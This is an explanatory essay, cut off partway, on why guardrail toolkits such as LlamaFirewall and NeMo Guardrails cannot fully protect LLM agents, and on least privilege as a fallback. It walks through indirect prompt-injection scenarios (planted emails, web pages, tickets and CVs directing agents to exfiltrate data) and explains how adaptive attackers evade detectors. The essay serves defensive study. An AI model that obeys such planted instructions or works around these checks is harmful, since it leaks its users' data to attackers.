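# Why guardrail toolkits cannot fully protect LLM agents, and least privilege as the fallback

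## Agents, prompt injection and guardrail toolkits

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a continuation of it. On its own it can answer a question or draft a letter, but a person has to act on what it wrote. An LLM agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as email, databases or a code interpreter, so that it can pursue a task over several steps without a person carrying out each one. Agents now edit software, analyse incidents and run office workflows. Access to tools also makes errors more harmful, because an agent that misreads a web page may send a file to a stranger, whereas a chatbot would only give a bad answer.

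Developers have responded with guardrail toolkits, which are software packages that inspect a model's inputs, outputs and attempted tool calls, and block or alter some of them. Security engineers have an older defense against the same kind of problem, which is to give a program only the permissions its job needs. How agents work determines how much protection a toolkit can offer and whether restricted permissions should back it up.

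### The agent loop

An agent runs in a loop. The model receives a text called its context, which contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and a record of the steps so far, and generates more text. If the new text contains a tool call, a structured request such as "send this email to this address", other software carries out the request and adds the result to the context. The model then runs again on the longer text. The loop ends when the model produces a final answer instead of another tool call.

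The division of labour between the model and the code around it matters for security. In the design that NVIDIA's *Security Guidelines for LLM Integrations* assumes, the model only writes text. A dispatch engine examines the text for a sign that a call is needed, extracts the details, makes the call with the user's authorisation attached and puts the response back into the prompt. A small gateway program sits between the dispatch engine and each outside service. It checks that the user may make the request, and it holds the passwords and keys so that the model never has them. When an agent is asked to send an email, for example, the model writes the request and ordinary code determines whether the email goes out. NVIDIA advises developers to write that code as if the model were a web browser under the user's complete control, with all its output untrusted.

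An office assistant might have three tools, which let it read its user's inbox, search the company drive and send email. Its user, a manager, asks it to answer anyone who is waiting for the October budget. On the first pass, the model writes a call to read the inbox, and the software adds the messages to the context. One is from a colleague who wants the figures, so the model uses the next two passes to write calls that search the drive and email the file to the colleague. On the fourth pass, it reports back to the manager. By then the context holds the manager's request, every message in the inbox and the budget. *Agentic AI and Security* (2025), a practical guide for software teams, describes the context as one large text document that grows as the user, the model and the tools add to it. Several people have written parts of the assistant's document, but only the manager should be giving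 it instructions.

### Prompt injection and plain mistakes

An attacker can exploit that mixture. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes reference lists of software weaknesses, defines "prompt injection" broadly. Its *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* applies the term whenever prompts alter a model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, even if the text is invisible to humans, as long as the model processes it. The sense that matters for defence is narrower and covers only text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can supply this text directly or, according to Microsoft's *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* (2026), through poisoned external content.

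In a direct injection, the attacker types the prompt. For example, an employee might word a request so that the office assistant ignores the company's rule against sending out salary files. Security researchers call a prompt that gets a model to ignore its rules in this way a jailbreak.

An indirect injection arrives in something the agent reads. Suppose an outsider emails the manager about an invoice and adds a paragraph telling the assistant to find the budget and forward it to an outside address. The manager asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The assistant reads the message, and if the model treats the paragraph as an instruction, it searches the drive and then emails the budget to the attacker. The attack requires no password and no mistake by the manager. *Agentic AI and Security* retells a similar case from an issue tracker, the shared list on which a company records faults and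 tasks. The tracker automatically took in tickets from the public. An attacker submitted a ticket with instructions to find text that looked like access tokens and post it in a comment on a publicly readable page. The employee had only used an agent to browse the tickets. Such attacks can work because models cannot reliably separate an instruction from text that merely contains one.

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. Suppose the manager asks the assistant to send the budget to Anna in finance, and the model picks the other Anna in the address book, who works for a supplier. The harm may be the same as in the attack, since the budget is now outside the company. A scanner that looks for malicious text won't catch this mistake, because there is no such text. A rule that forbids the assistant to email outside addresses stops both messages, because it checks only the address. Attacks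 can still be harder to stop than accidents, because attackers can study a defence and try again.

### LlamaFirewall, step by step

Meta's LlamaFirewall is a useful example of a guardrail toolkit because its developers have published both the code and a detailed account of what it is meant to do. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) describes a framework that Meta runs in production and that combines three main checks.

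PromptGuard 2 is a small classifier that scans text from users and tools and scores how strongly it resembles an attack. LlamaFirewall blocks text that scores above a chosen threshold. *MAS-Guard* (2026), a study of guardrails for groups of agents, set that threshold at 0.9 when it ran LlamaFirewall for comparison. PromptGuard 2 is designed to detect explicit jailbreak techniques, such as a command to ignore earlier instructions. Its predecessor was also meant to detect subtler attempts to redirect an agent, but it flagged too much harmless text because it had no information about what the user wanted. Meta's team therefore limited the second version to explicit techniques.

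AlignmentCheck uses a second, larger language model to judge the agent and catch subtle injections. After each step, the judge receives the user's original goal, a record of the steps so far and the action the agent has just chosen, and decides whether the action pursues some other goal. In one published trace, the user had asked an agent to visit the websites of two named people and send them feedback. The judge passed the agent's first page request, to one of the two sites, and flagged the next, to a site the user had never mentioned. The judge is instructed to assume, when in doubt, that an action is aligned. Because it is itself a language model, an injection could target it too. Chennabasappa and colleagues therefore keep raw tool output away from it, and they still call the component experimental.

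CodeShield checks the code that the agent writes. It uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to look for known insecure patterns defined in a set of rules.

In the worked example, a user asks an LLM agent to plan a five-day beach trip for under $2,000. The agent browses travel sites, compares flights and hotels, and can send requests to web addresses to fetch booking data. An attacker has hidden an instruction on a page of a popular review site to forget the task, summarise the user's chat history and send the summary to the attacker's server.

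The agent loads the page, and PromptGuard 2 scans it. If the check fires, LlamaFirewall drops the page from the context, so the model never receives the hidden text and can continue planning from other sources. If PromptGuard 2 misses the text, it enters the context and the agent may take up the attacker's goal. If the agent then stops comparing hotels and starts summarising the chat, AlignmentCheck should detect that it has left the task. If it does, LlamaFirewall halts the run. If AlignmentCheck also misses the change, the agent prepares a request to the attacker's server, with the user's destination, dates, budget and any names from the conversation in the web address. Chennabasappa and colleagues note that the agent reaches this step only if neither check has fired. They list no further check on the request itself, so the data are then sent to the attacker. CodeShield does not apply here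 because a travel agent writes no code.

Sometimes only one of the two layers covers an attack. Meta's online documentation, *LlamaFirewall Workflow and Detection Components*, describes a variant in which a travel site's reply presents sending passport scans and card details to an outside address as a helpful step in planning the holiday. Nothing in the reply resembles a jailbreak, and Meta lists AlignmentCheck as the only component that covers it.

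A second scenario shows how CodeShield handles an accidental flaw. A developer asks a coding agent to let users be filtered by email domain. The agent finds a popular post whose example pastes the user's input straight into a database query, a well-known flaw that lets outsiders run their own queries. PromptGuard 2 correctly raises no alarm, because the post contains no prompt injection. The agent copies the pattern, and CodeShield analyses the change. If it detects the flaw, it rejects the change, and the agent revises the code until CodeShield accepts it. If it detects nothing, the flawed query goes into the product. Chennabasappa and colleagues' summary of the scenario, that unsafe code never lands, therefore holds only for flaws that CodeShield recognises. They acknowledge elsewhere that it may miss vulnerabilities that are subtle or depend on context.

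A check can do damage when it fires, too. *ToolSafe* (2026), which proposes a rival design, calls LlamaFirewall's method "detect-and-abort" and objects that stopping the agent interrupts harmless tasks when ordinary and injected instructions are mixed. If AlignmentCheck mistook a detour to a page about visa rules for a change of goal, the traveller would get no itinerary. The check itself can also break down. In *MAS-Guard*'s set-up, an error in one of LlamaFirewall's scanners let the content through, which engineers call failing open. Microsoft built its injection detector to fail closed, so that an error counts as an attack.

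### Detectors and deterministic checks

Other toolkits put their checks in other places. NeMo Guardrails is a Python library whose checks, called "rails", can apply to user input, retrieved documents, the course of a conversation, tool calls and the model's output, according to NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types*. Guardrails AI is a Python framework that lets developers combine ready-made tests for particular risks into guards on a model's input and output, and also helps models produce structured data, according to its *What is Guardrails?* page. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, released in April 2026, centres on a policy engine. This software runs outside the model, intercepts each of the agent's actions before execution, and allows or refuses it under written rules.

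Researchers sort these products by where they sit in an agent system. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) classifies NeMo Guardrails and LlamaFirewall as engines that screen a model's inputs and outputs, and Microsoft's toolkit as a gateway between an agent and its tools. *AgentWall* (2026) similarly distinguishes filtering text from intercepting concrete actions. These categories are helpful but rough, because NeMo Guardrails also has rails for tool calls and LlamaFirewall's AlignmentCheck reviews actions.

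A more important distinction is between detectors and deterministic checks. A detector, such as PromptGuard 2 or AlignmentCheck, estimates whether a text or an action is malicious, and it can be wrong. In the office assistant, a detector might give the outsider's email a score of 0.93 and block it, then give a reworded version 0.88 and let it pass. A deterministic check is a rule in ordinary code that always gives the same result for the same request, such as "The assistant may send email only to addresses inside the company." This rule applies however persuasive the outsider's paragraph is. In the travel scenario, a rule that allowed requests only to a list of booking sites would have refused the last step, regardless of the two detectors' results.

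A check that always gives the same verdict on the same text can still be unreliable. Microsoft, for example, includes an injection detector that compares text with fixed patterns of known attack phrases. Wording is an unreliable sign of malice, and the company notes that a paraphrase with the same meaning gets past the detector. A list of permitted tools is more reliable because code can determine with certainty whether a tool is on the list, although this doesn't show that the list is well chosen.

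Many toolkits combine rule-based and model-based checks. According to Meta's *LlamaFirewall Architecture*, LlamaFirewall includes a classifier and a judge model alongside pattern-matching scanners and the rule-based CodeShield. *AgentGuardian* (2026), which develops access rules for agents, describes LlamaFirewall as having rules that developers can edit but core judgements that are model-based. According to *AgentTrust* (2026), NeMo's rails rely on conditions that either match keywords or consult a language model. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit also combines the two kinds, although Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* presents it as deterministic policy enforcement, in contrast to probabilistic guardrails. The launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), assigns the risk of goal hijacking to a "semantic intent classifier" inside the policy engine,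 and the package can also call LlamaFirewall. The same package includes lists of permitted tools and limits on the number of calls.

It would be wrong, then, to picture toolkits on one side and permissions on the other. A company that installs a toolkit may get a permission system in the same download. What is in dispute is which kind of check a company should rely on when the others have failed. Chennabasappa and colleagues offer LlamaFirewall as a final layer of defence, and cite the absence of deterministic solutions as a reason for having one. The opposing view gives that last position to permissions. It consists of three claims:

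1. No guardrail toolkit can guarantee protection against every vulnerability. NVIDIA says that its guardrails "are not perfect" and Microsoft that no security layer is "a silver bullet", but an admission that present toolkits fall short is weaker than a claim that none could succeed.
2. A deployed agent therefore carries residual risk, meaning the likelihood and size of the harm that remains after all the chosen safeguards are in place.
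3. The best way to bound that risk is to restrict what the agent may do, on the principle of least privilege, which holds that a program should have only the permissions its task needs. Permissions then act as a backstop that limits the harm when detectors have failed.

The third claim does not follow from the other two. Even if every toolkit misses some attacks and some risk always remains, restricting permissions may not be the best answer, because an office assistant is only useful if it can read mail, open files and write to people.

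## What the toolkits cover and how much they miss

A guardrail toolkit can leave an agent exposed because it lacks a check for some kind of vulnerability or because its check misses a particular attack. If the office assistant's toolkit scans only incoming mail, it can't stop the assistant from sending the budget to the wrong Anna. It will also let the outsider's reworded email through if that email scores just below the scanner's threshold. Developers can add a missing check, but reducing missed attacks is harder because a detector that catches more of them usually blocks more harmless text too.

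### Gaps in coverage

Finding the checks a toolkit lacks requires a list of vulnerabilities to compare it with. The usual list is the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, a ranking of broad risks first published in 2023. Security teams use it as a checklist, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. OWASP (2026) released the latest edition in August and says it is based on thousands of real incidents. The top three risks, in order, are prompt injection, sensitive information disclosure, and excessive agency, in which an agent acts beyond its intended scope. The other seven are supply chain risks, data and model poisoning, unbounded consumption, misinformation, hidden context exposure, weaknesses in the numerical indexes that many systems use to retrieve documents, and improper output handling.

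In April 2026, Microsoft checked version 1.1.0 of its Agent Governance Toolkit against an earlier edition of the list. It concluded that the toolkit fully mitigated none of the ten risks, partly covered nine and left one out of scope. The assessors scanned the code twice, independently, noted the lines that implement each claimed safeguard, and then tried to bypass every safeguard. Microsoft labels the result an internal self-assessment, not an audit. A vendor has little reason to invent faults in its own product, so the gaps are probably real, but an outside auditor might find more.

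The assessment uses the categories of 2023:

| Risk | What can go wrong | What the toolkit has | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Crafted text overrides the developer's instructions | A scan of input for known attack patterns | No scan of tool results, where indirect injections arrive |
| Insecure output handling | Other software trusts the model's output | A check on Python code | No check on other languages or ordinary text |
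| Training data poisoning | Tampered data distort the model | A check on what enters the agent's memory | Training itself is out of scope |
| Model denial of service | Heavy requests exhaust computing power or money | Limits on tool calls and running time | The spending tracker only warns |
| Supply chain vulnerabilities | A third-party component is flawed | A scan of software packages | The scan reports problems but does not block |
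| Sensitive information disclosure | Outputs or logs reveal confidential data | A search for two kinds of personal number in tool calls | No check on the model's replies |
| Insecure plugin design | A tool accepts untrusted input | Lists of permitted and forbidden tools | The tool scanner's findings do not affect the decision |
| Excessive agency | The agent acts beyond its intended scope | Permitted tools, call limits, human approval | Only a person can trigger the emergency stop |
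| Overreliance | People accept wrong output | A measure of unusual behaviour | No fact-checking |
| Model theft | Someone copies a proprietary model | Nothing direct | Out of scope, because the toolkit does not host models |

Risks labelled "partly covered" get very different levels of protection. For excessive agency, the toolkit refuses any tool that isn't on the permitted list, and it can hold every tool call until a person approves it. For overreliance, it is supposed to block any action in which the model's confidence falls below 0.8, but this threshold has no effect because none of the toolkit's adapters, the code that connects it to particular agent frameworks, supplies a confidence value.

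For six of the ten risks, Microsoft found that the package contained a detection module, but the code that allows or blocks an agent's actions did not use it. Most adapters share one routine that runs before an action and another that runs after it. No adapter called the injection detector before an action. The module that tracks an agent's use of tokens, the units in which models process text, warned when the agent went over budget but never stopped it. The shared routine that runs after an action measured how far the output had drifted from a baseline but always approved it.

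If a company installed this version for its office assistant, the injection detector listed among the features would not scan any mail until a developer wrote code to call it and act on the result. Even then, the outsider's email would enter the context unscanned, because it arrives as a tool result and the detector covers only input. Microsoft says it deliberately separated detection from enforcement to leave enforcement policy to the operator. But it recommends that the toolkit supply the connecting code as an option, and estimates that one round of this work would close gaps in five categories. The adapter for Microsoft's own Agent Framework already had some of these connections.

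The toolkit also created a risk by logging the full content of every tool call by default. If the assistant emailed a salary list to the finance director, anyone who could read the log could read the salaries. The assessors called this the most reliable route to disclosure in the system, because the log is always on, and asked for a priority fix.

Microsoft's launch post (2026) could easily have given buyers a better impression, because it advertised evidence collection "covering all 10 risk categories" of a separate OWASP list for agentic applications. That claim is compatible with the results for the LLM list because Microsoft checked only whether the toolkit had a relevant capability for the agentic risks, whereas for the LLM risks it checked whether the capability blocked anything and withstood an attempt to bypass it. The assessors expected the stricter test to reveal similar gaps in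 the agentic categories.

These findings apply to one early version. *Microsoft AI Agent Governance Toolkit*, a set of personal notes on the product, dates version 3.3.0 to 27 April 2026, so some of the missing connections may now exist. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a newer assessment against the LLM list. In the 2026 ranking, excessive agency, one of the toolkit's strongest areas, has risen from eighth to third, but sensitive information disclosure, one of its weakest, is now second.

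Like Microsoft, Lakera leaves part of the list to its customers. It sells a detector called Lakera Guard, but according to Lakera's *Security Framework Coverage*, some OWASP categories depend on controls in the customer's own architecture.

Coverage can also be thin within a category. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) examines eight familiar web vulnerabilities that can reappear when a model sits between the user and components such as databases and browsers. It reports that the ready-made validators in Guardrails AI "did not directly apply to most of our cases", with the exception of one for database queries. This finding is about what the validators are designed to check, and the paper gives no detection rate. Several of the eight vulnerabilities fall under improper output handling, which has been on OWASP's list since 2023, so a toolkit could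 have a check in that category and still not cover most of them.

### What vendors measure

When a toolkit does have a check, it matters how often that check works. NVIDIA tested NeMo Guardrails with Garak, an open-source scanner that sends an application known attack prompts and records how many it resists. NVIDIA's *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* reports the results for a sample chatbot running on gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which OpenAI released in September 2023. NVIDIA scanned the bare model, then added general instructions to the prompt, then dialogue rails that refuse unwanted topics, and finally moderation rails, which use a language model to check input and output.

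The fullest configuration resisted every attack in nine of the twelve categories, but adding safeguards did not always raise the measured protection. In "dan", a group of role-play jailbreaks named after the phrase "Do Anything Now", resistance fell from 61.3% to 52.7% when the moderation rails were added. NVIDIA does not explain the fall, which may be chance variation between runs. In another category, general instructions alone lowered resistance even more, from 92.8% to 69.5%.

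A preview of NVIDIA's revised *LLM Vulnerability Scanning* page has results for Llama 3.3 70B, which Meta released in December 2024. The fullest configuration scored 100% in fourteen of sixteen categories, including "dan". It scored only 47% in "topic", which concerns forbidden subjects, and 11% in "tap", which is named after an automated method of writing jailbreaks. Because NVIDIA changed both the model and the categories, readers can't tell from the two sets of results whether the rails improved.

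NVIDIA acknowledges that neither scan measured how often the rails blocked legitimate requests. This omission is serious because a chatbot that refused every message would score 100% throughout.

Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta tested PromptGuard 2, the small classifier in LlamaFirewall, on a private set of English prompts from sources that they had not used in training. They set the threshold to give a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless prompts. At that setting, the larger of its two versions had a recall of 97.5%, meaning that it caught 97.5% of the attacks. The smaller, faster version had a recall of 88.7%, and the original PromptGuard 21.2%. Outsiders can't repeat the test because the set is private, and the only attacks in it were direct jailbreaks, the kind that Meta designed the classifier to detect.

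LlamaFirewall's other checks missed more on Meta's own tests. Meta ran AlignmentCheck on 600 simulated agent tasks, half of which contained an attack. It caught over 80% of the attacks and wrongly flagged less than 4% of the harmless tasks. CodeShield found 79% of the insecure code in a hand-labelled sample.

The team also measured the combined effect of PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that gives agents 97 realistic tasks and plants malicious instructions in the results of their tool calls. It applied the checks to existing recordings of ten models rather than running agents with LlamaFirewall in place. It counted a successful attack as prevented, or a harmless task as lost, if either check flagged the recording.

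With both checks, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 17.6% without protection to 1.75%, and the share of tasks the agents completed fell from 47.7% to 42.7%. LlamaFirewall therefore stopped about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, but the agents also completed about a tenth fewer tasks.

PromptGuard 2 on its own cut the success rate only to 7.5%, so it missed more than two in five of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, compared with one in forty on the private set. The comparison isn't exact, because the private-set figure is recall on all attacks and the AgentDojo figure covers only those that succeeded. Still, the classifier did far worse on attacks from a different source. Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that even AgentDojo represents a narrow class of attacks, so the combined figure may not carry over to others either.

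### What outside tests found

Three studies from 2025 compared detectors from several vendors on the same prompts, though each study has limitations. Kumar, Birur and colleagues (2025), who wrote *No Free Lunch With Guardrails*, work for Enkrypt AI, which sells one of the products they tested. They ran dedicated classifiers, commercial services and general-purpose models used as judges on five sets of attacks and five sets of harmless prompts. Some of the harmless prompts dealt with medicine or law and contained words that might trigger false alarms.

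Each product received an F1 score, a number from 0 to 1 that combines recall with precision, the share of flagged items that are attacks. Microsoft's Azure service scored 0.995 or more on four of the harmless sets but 0.010 on one of the attack sets. Amazon's Bedrock service did almost the reverse, scoring 0.994 on a set of advanced jailbreaks but 0.112 on a collection of popular, harmless prompts. On the attacks, Guardrails AI scored between 0.600 and 0.819, and NeMo Guardrails, running on GPT-4o mini, scored between 0.840 and 0.978.

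Some of the best results came from large models that reasoned step by step before judging a prompt. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, used this way, scored between 0.769 and 0.988 on the attacks but took 8.6 seconds per prompt. An agent that ran this check at each of ten steps would spend about 86 seconds waiting.

Lowering a single detector's threshold catches more attacks but inevitably flags more harmless text. A better detector can catch more attacks while flagging less harmless text. Kumar and colleagues conclude that any attempt to reduce missed attacks must make a guardrail less useful, but their data support only a weaker claim. Enkrypt AI's own service scored higher than Guardrails AI on all ten sets and was also faster, so on these figures a customer who switched would give up nothing.

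*Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM Research, 2025) compared fifteen defences, including IBM's own Granite Guardian. The team trained several simple classifiers and tested them on 11,387 prompts from the same sources as the training data, then on 10,703 prompts from new sources. The best classifier, from the same model family as PromptGuard 2, kept most of its recall on the prompts from new sources, but its precision fell from 97.8% to 53.3%, meaning that nearly half of its alarms were false.

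There were two causes. The classifier flagged about 2.9% of the harmless prompts in the second collection, compared with 0.4% in the first. Attacks were also rarer, at 3.5% of the prompts instead of 16%, so there were more harmless prompts per attack that could trigger a false alarm.

The researchers also tested a check modelled on NeMo's input rail, with Vicuna-13b, a small open model, as the judge. It flagged over a third of the harmless prompts in the first collection and well over half in the second. This result doesn't apply directly to NVIDIA's product, because IBM had altered the instructions and Kumar and colleagues got much better scores with a stronger model. But it does show why it matters that NVIDIA left out legitimate requests, since a check like this can look strong when nobody counts the false alarms.

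Palit and Woods (2025), at the University of Edinburgh, had no product of their own among the tools they compared in *Evaluating the Efficacy of LLM Safety Solutions*. They identified thirteen tools but could test only seven because several vendors did not take part. They wrote or generated 500 prompts for four sample applications, including a translator and a financial adviser. Lakera Guard did best overall but still missed half of the attacks.

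Accuracy, the share of all prompts that a tool classifies correctly, can also be misleading here because 75.8% of the benchmark's 500 prompts were malicious. A tool that flagged every prompt would have been 75.8% accurate, compared with 60.8% for Lakera Guard. GPT-3.5 Turbo, included as a simple judge for comparison, had the highest accuracy at 84.8%, but it flagged 43.8% of the harmless prompts.

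The next table sets these results beside Meta's. The false positive rates for IBM's tests are calculations from the published recall and precision.

| Detector | Test prompts | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard 2, larger version | Meta's private English set | 97.5% | 1% |
| IBM's best simple classifier | Familiar sources | 96.3% | 0.4% |
| IBM's best simple classifier | Unfamiliar sources | 91.0% | 2.9% |
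| Granite Guardian 3.0 | IBM's first collection | 91.6% | 1.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | IBM's second collection | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| NeMo-style check with Vicuna-13b | IBM's first collection | 84.7% | 36% |
| NeMo-style check with Vicuna-13b | IBM's second collection | 51.9% | 63% |
| Lakera Guard | Palit and Woods's 500 prompts | 50.1% | 5.7% |
| Lakera Guard | An existing public set of 662 prompts | 70.7% | 0.7% |

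Readers can't rank the products from these rows, because the prompts differ and some samples are small. Palit and Woods had only 121 harmless prompts, so Lakera Guard's 5.7% false positive rate amounts to about seven mistakes. When they added each application's standing instructions to the prompts, Lakera Guard's accuracy rose to 74.6% and its false positive rate rose to 14%. The table suggests that recall depends on both the detector and the test set, so a buyer can't assume that a reported figure will hold for the company's own mail.

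Most of the attacks in the outside tests were messages that a user might type to a chatbot, so the results are less informative about instructions hidden in the emails and web pages an agent reads. The tested products are also at least a year old, and vendors may have improved them since.

### The arithmetic of rare attacks

In the benchmarks, between 3.5% and 76% of the prompts were attacks. Real traffic may contain far fewer, in which case the same error rates would produce more false alarms for each attack caught. Suppose a large company's agents read one million documents a day, ten of them malicious, and PromptGuard 2 performs as well as it did on Meta's private set, with 97.5% recall and a 1% false positive rate.

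- The detector catches 10 × 0.975 = 9.75 malicious documents a day, on average.
- It misses the remaining 0.25 a day, or about 91 a year.
- It also flags 999,990 × 0.01, or about 10,000, harmless documents a day.

Only about one alarm in a thousand is real. If a person spent a minute on each alarm, the company would need about 21 people working eight-hour shifts to review them. If the toolkit blocked everything it flagged, the agents would lose 10,000 legitimate documents a day, perhaps including an invoice someone had asked them to pay. The false positive rate would have to fall to about one in 100,000, a thousand times lower than in Meta's test, for even half the alarms to be real.

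The company could raise the threshold to reduce false alarms, but the detector would then miss more attacks. It could also save time by using the smaller version of PromptGuard 2, but at 88.7% recall, that version would miss about 412 malicious documents a year instead of 91.

The model may ignore the instructions in a missed document, so not every miss leads to a successful attack. The unguarded agents in Chennabasappa and colleagues' AgentDojo recordings fell for 17.6% of the attacks. If the company's agents did so at the same rate, about 16 of the 91 documents missed each year would do harm. That might be tolerable for an agent that drafts meeting notes but not for one that makes payments. The calculation also assumes that the ten malicious documents resemble the attacks in Meta's private set and that their writers don't try to evade the detector.

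### Fixed tests and adaptive attackers

Nearly all the results so far come from running a detector on a fixed set of attacks and counting the misses. The attacks are often ones that worked against earlier models, and none of them changes in response to the detector. Meta's AgentDojo test is an especially clear case because the team replayed recordings made without LlamaFirewall, so the attacker could not have reacted to it.

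A real attacker may adapt to the detector. PromptGuard 2 is free to download, so an attacker can privately test whether it flags a message before sending it. Recall is an average over all the attacks in a test, but the attacker chooses which attack to send. A detector with 97.5% recall misses 25 out of a thousand different attacks. An attacker who finds one of those 25 can use only that one, and the detector's recall against that attacker is then zero until its developers update it. Repeated attempts also help the attacker, because only one has to get through.

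Detectors can also score misleadingly well on fixed test sets because their developers know what such sets contain and may train on the same public collections or similar ones. IBM's simple classifiers lost precision when the sources changed. Fixed sets of harmless prompts can mislead in the same way. SmoothLLM, a published defence that alters a prompt several times to break hidden attack strings, showed no weakness on harmless prompts in its original evaluation, but when Zizzo and colleagues tested it on a broader range, it blocked many ordinary yes-or-no questions.

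In the IBM team's benchmark, cheap classifiers did about as well as much larger models on the public data. The team concludes that either those data represent the variety of attacks well, and companies have little reason to pay for the larger models, or they don't, and nobody has yet shown that the larger models cope better with new attacks.

Defences do much worse when tested against adaptive attackers, who know the defence and change their attacks in response to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences this way and achieved attack success rates above 90% against most of them, although the original papers had reported rates near zero for most.

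Not every attacker will go to that trouble. Palit and Woods limited their benchmark to simple techniques because earlier research had found that the vast majority of real attacks on machine-learning systems use them. Chennabasappa and colleagues also describe explicit jailbreaks as a common starting point for novices and automated tools. A detector that recognises well-known attacks is useful against people who copy them, and a fixed test gives a fair idea of how well it will work against those people. The recall measured on that test is closer to a best case when an attacker studies the detector first.

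## Whether any toolkit could guarantee protection

In computer security, a guarantee is a stated property that holds for every input and every attacker within stated assumptions. For example, a guarantee might be that an office assistant never emails an address outside the company, provided that all its email passes through a particular gateway. This must hold whatever text the assistant reads, and engineers can check that all its email does pass through the gateway.

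A high test score does not guarantee protection. If a detector catches all 1,000 attacks in a random sample, we can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than about 0.3% of attacks from the same source. The test gives no such limit for attacks from other sources.

Since a toolkit could stop every attack by blocking every message, the real question is whether it could do so and still let ordinary work through. The case that none could rests on four premises:

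1. A model receives instructions and data as one stream of tokens and enforces no boundary between them.
2. Whether a text is an attack depends on its meaning and context, which a detector can only estimate.
3. Nobody can list all the ways to phrase an attack.
4. Attackers adapt to the defence.

### One stream of tokens

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack on databases. Programs use the language SQL to send commands to many databases. A website that lets staff look up customers might paste whatever they type into a command such as "find the customers with this surname". Someone who types a piece of SQL instead of a surname can change the command and perhaps extract the whole database. The coding agent in LlamaFirewall's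 second scenario copied this flaw.

Developers can fix it with a parameterised query. They send the database a command with a gap in it and supply the surname separately, so the database treats whatever fills the gap as a surname, even if it looks like a command. Nobody has to recognise malicious surnames, and the protection holds for every input as long as developers use such a query each time.

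A language model has no built-in separation between instructions and data. It receives the developer's instructions, the manager's request and the outsider's email as one sequence of tokens, from which it predicts the next token. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate can hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it, and the model may comply. Developers can put tags around the CV to mark it as data, which makes the attack harder, but the tags are also tokens in the same sequence. He concludes that prompt injection "may never be totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be. The word "may" is appropriate because he is describing how current models work, which doesn't prove anything about future ones.

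This premise is about the model, and a toolkit sits outside the model. If a toolkit removed every attack before it reached the model, the missing boundary between instructions and data would do no harm. But when a detector misses an attack, nothing in the model guarantees that it will treat the text as data.

### Meaning and context

Suppose the manager's inbox contains this message: "Our auditors have moved. Please send the October budget to their new address." The assistant should send the file if the auditors have moved, but not if an attacker wrote the message. The genuine and malicious messages can be identical, so a detector that examines only the text has to treat them alike. If it flags the message 70% of the time, it catches 70% of the attacks and blocks 70% of the genuine requests. More training data can't help, because the text doesn't contain the information needed to tell the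 two cases apart.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) generalises the point. An attacker can lie about any fact that bears on an action, choosing a lie that would make the action appropriate if it were true. A toolkit can verify some facts, for example by looking up a supposed auditor in the company directory. But each verification method covers only some claims, and attackers can keep inventing new circumstances. The paper concludes that a fully autonomous agent will always face a trade-off between complying too readily and refusing too often, although it adds that defences are not futile. The argument is mostly informal. An appendix proves a version of the trade-off, but mathematics can't determine the social norms that make an action appropriate.

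A toolkit that blocked all outside instructions would also block legitimate ones. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that a user has asked to summarise an issue on GitLab, a site where programmers track faults. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and decides to summarise both, which is what the user would want. Agents also have to follow a tool's documentation to use the tool. According to the paper, whether new text is a helpful adjustment or an injection depends on where it came from and how far it changes the task.

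The argument from identical messages is the best reason to doubt that any toolkit could recognise every attack, because it doesn't depend on the faults of current detectors. But it applies only to attacks that could pass for ordinary business. A detector might catch nearly every request to send all of a company's passwords to a stranger, because few companies would have a good reason to do that.

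### Endless phrasings and adaptive attackers

David C warns against filters that block known phrases, because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, note that attackers can also change the formatting, characters or language while keeping the meaning. This variety defeats a list of forbidden phrases, but not necessarily a detector that has learned what the phrasings have in common. There are infinitely many even numbers, for example, yet a program can identify any of them from the last digit. The common feature of attacks is their meaning in context, so once a toolkit does more than match phrases, the number of possible phrasings adds little to the argument from identical messages.

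Attackers who adapt can search for the cases a defence misses, as the tests of twelve published defences showed. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, this search can be efficient because a model represents text as points in a continuous space, where optimisation methods can look for inputs that seem harmless but cause a violation.

A guarantee has to cover every attacker, so the case against one doesn't depend on attackers adapting. Adaptation matters because it makes rare failures common. If attackers didn't adapt, a company might reasonably accept a detector that missed one attack in a thousand.

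### What the impossibility theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove that these doubts are justified. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, ask whether a filter could judge a model's output by its meaning, for instance by rejecting every program that works as malware. They first use Rice's theorem (1953), which states that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

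A program could run a calculation and delete the user's files only if the calculation finishes. To classify this program as safe or harmful, a filter must determine whether the calculation finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every calculation.

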